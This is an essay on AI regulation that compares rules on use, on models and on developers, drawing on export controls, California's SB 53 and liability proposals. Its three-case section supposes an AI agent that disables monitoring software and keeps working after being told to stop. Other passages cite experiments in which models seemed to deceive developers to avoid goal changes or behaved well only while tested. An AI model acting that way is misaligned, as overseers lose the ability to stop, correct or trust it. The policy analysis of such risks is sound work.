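A model's size is a poorer guide to what it can do than a plant's capacity is to what it can produce. By Huxiu's figures, a list that covered models with more than two trillion parameters would include Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, but not DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. V4-Pro uses only about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, so total size no longer shows how much computing a model does, let alone how dangerous it is.

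Some of the Chinese entries also depend on use. The draft would prohibit exports of certain high-performance agents designed mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, but only restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register each export in advance and state its recipient, destination and intended use.

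The commerce ministry has also answered, for its own list, the question that the June order left open in the United States. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a software connection would not count as exporting it. Installing the model on computers abroad would count, though companies could get automatic licences in lower-risk cases, such as using their own overseas cloud. The list would not cover technology that is already public, and companies could get automatic licences to open-source more technology. The draft therefore mainly controls who obtains the technology itself, and a foreign criminal would not need an export licence to use a restricted Chinese model online.

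### The case for rules on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would target the large companies at the frontier of AI development. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates than one based on compute, because companies change more slowly than models.

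One argument for regulating the developer is that AI companies resemble banks. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. An AI company can likewise create risks that have little to do with the properties of one model. It might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, long before any customer has access.

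California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a model threshold with a company threshold. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if that materially increases catastrophic risk.

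State laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks leave companies much freedom to decide what counts as safe enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal for a federal framework by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), counted three states with such laws by August 2026. It argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

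A spending threshold can also miss an efficient company. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it suggests that a developer could build a capable model while spending far less than $1 billion a year.

### Three cases

Suppose a recruiter's chatbot scores women lower than equally qualified men. At another company, an intruder posing as a security tester gets a model to write code for attacking a hospital. A third company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. When an employee tells the agent to stop a task, the agent disables the monitoring software and continues.

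| Case | Rule on use | Rule on the model | Rule on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Applies to the employer, who makes the decision and can correct it | Tests may reveal a general bias, but not how this employer uses the scores | Little effect, unless the developer sells hiring tools |
| Cyberattack | Can punish the intruder, if anyone identifies them | Can require tests and safeguards before release | Can also require the company to report incidents and guard its less restricted models |
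| Agent ignores its operator | Finds no prohibited purpose | Can require tests for deception and resistance to shutdown | Can also cover the same behaviour inside the company before release |

The hiring case favours rules on use. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's model duties, companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A provider could handle all four well and still supply a model that ranks women unfairly. The recruiter can compare the scores of the men and women who applied, which the provider usually cannot do.

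In the cyberattack example, rules on use are enforced only after the attack. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, but the intruder may be abroad and unidentified. Safeguards built into the model don't depend on what the intruder claims to be doing. However, they also block honest testers, so the provider soon has to ask who the customer is and whether the hospital agreed to the test. A rule on the model therefore still requires some information about use.

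In the agent's case, a know-your-customer check would find nothing wrong, because the company is a real business, its request to maintain the servers is lawful, and any statement it signed about its intended use would be true. The provider also could not "know" of a prohibited end use in the sense of export law, because nobody planned one. Software could watch the agent's actions and stop it, but that would monitor the model rather than the customer.

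Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such tendencies arise during training, so users can do little to detect or correct them. They cite early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers disagree about what these results predict. The tests that a rule on models requires may also miss these tendencies if a model behaves well only while being tested. That is a reason to include the developer's monitoring and incident reports, which continue after the test.

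### A regime built from export practice

A government could control dangerous uses the way export controls do, and add separate rules for models and developers. The following design combines existing rules and proposals, and nobody appears to have proposed it as a whole.

The law would begin with a short list of prohibited uses, such as work on chemical weapons and unauthorised attacks on computers. Part 744 of the US export rules is the obvious template. Using AI for hiring is legal, so it would not be on the list, but employers would remain responsible for meeting the conditions on that use.

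A provider would break the law if it knowingly served a customer engaged in a listed use. "Knowing" would have the same broad meaning as in US export law. This test applies to one customer at a time, unlike the Council's abandoned Article 4c. The law would therefore also need to give large providers a general duty to maintain reasonable safeguards, like the one in the EU's ban on nudification apps.

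An official list of red flags would help providers decide when to ask questions. The September 2026 advisory on distillation already does this for one kind of misuse, and BIS's 29 examples show how specific such a list can be. For cybersecurity, one flag might be a self-described tester who cannot name the owner of the target system. A flag would require the provider to make inquiries, but not to ban the user automatically. Because offenders would also read the list, it could describe warning signs without revealing the exact settings of providers' detection software.

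Providers that inquired properly, kept a record and reported unresolved suspicions would receive legal protection if a customer lied to them. US banks have similar protection when they report suspicious transactions, and Egan and Heim modeled their cloud-computing scheme on banking. Dean Ball has proposed protecting developers from liability for their users' misuse if they join a private oversight body. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary of the proposal, the government would license these bodies and review their work, and Ball considers the arrangement transitional.

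Officials could still act quickly by sending a notice to one provider, as BIS does with its "is informed" letters. The notice would have to name the customers, uses or capabilities it restricts and explain the risk. It might expire after 30 days unless a second agency or a judge renewed it. Rasser's call for proportionate remedies and Mayer Brown's suggestion that BIS publish technical thresholds for models of concern are consistent with this approach.

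Finally, authorities would carry out random checks on deployers, since providers cannot see whether a recruiter reviews a model's rankings. Suppose skipping this review saves an agency €20,000 a year. The AI Act caps fines for breaching a deployer's duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small companies, so an agency with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000. To make cheating unprofitable through that fine alone, the authority would have to catch more than 13 per cent of violators each year (20,000 ÷ 150,000). Export agencies inspect a far smaller share of shipments. Random checks would still help officials estimate how many deployers break the rules, but complaints and lawsuits from applicants would have to provide much of the deterrence.

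The measures discussed so far would not reliably stop the agent that disabled its monitoring software. To do that, the regime would need testing duties like the EU's and reports on internal use like California's. Wang and colleagues would allow technical thresholds only if rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. When an agent has no ill-intentioned user, rules on use are impractical almost by definition. Whether the other conditions are met depends on how capable the agent is and what it can control.

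### Would providers refuse too many customers?

A company that fears liability may turn away honest people. Suppose a provider earns €200 from a customer but expects to pay €1 million if that customer proves to be a prohibited user. If one in 54 flagged customers is a prohibited user, as in the earlier screening example, the expected loss from serving a flagged customer is about €18,500. A one-in-54 chance is hardly a "high probability", but a court would judge the provider after the harm had happened, so a cautious company might refuse all flagged customers.

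If a proper inquiry costs €20 and legally protects the provider from liability, the provider has good reason to ask before refusing a customer. Customers who cannot share the answer, such as a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement, may still lose access. They would need to appeal to someone who can correct the decision. OpenAI's support staff currently cannot do this for its cyber verification.

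### Would private companies become police?

Providers would search private conversations and report customers to the state without the limits that usually apply to police. A provider that gains protection by reporting has a reason to send officials every doubtful case. US financial firms, for example, file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, many about lawful transactions.

A short list of uses would limit the searches, and the law could protect only reports that a trained person had reviewed. If customers held the records, providers' staff would also read less. These measures would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it. However, providers already search for misuse under their own policies, and a law could at least set common limits and give customers a right to challenge the result.

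### Could officials govern by secret order?

ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". A law that formally authorised notices to single companies could make this easier. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may comply without a court challenge, as Anthropic did in June, and its customers may never learn the reason.

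An expiry date would force officials to defend each notice, and a public version with the sensitive details removed would let competitors see whether the government treats everyone alike. Review by a second agency takes time, so in an emergency it would have to come after the notice. But courts often defer to the executive on national security, and a reviewer who sees only the government's evidence may approve nearly everything.

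### Would users move to open or foreign models?

Hoefer warns that broad US controls could push companies and allies towards alternatives outside American influence and leave officials knowing less about where models go. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the Clinton administration loosened controls on encryption software in 1996, after it became clear that they had left innocent users abroad less secure and harmed American companies.

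A short list of prohibited uses gives a tutor or an ordinary programmer little reason to switch models. The people most likely to switch are those the rules are meant to stop. China's draft catalogue would leave them alternatives, because it does not cover published models or online access to restricted ones. Other governments would have to adopt similar limits on hosted models, and those limits would still not affect downloaded copies.

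Switching to another model can mean settling for a second choice, as Zhipu's employees did after Claude Fable 5's safeguards frustrated them. A recruiter, by contrast, gains little legal advantage from switching. An employer in Paris has the same duties whether it ranks applicants with a Chinese or an American model, and the same authority can inspect its records.
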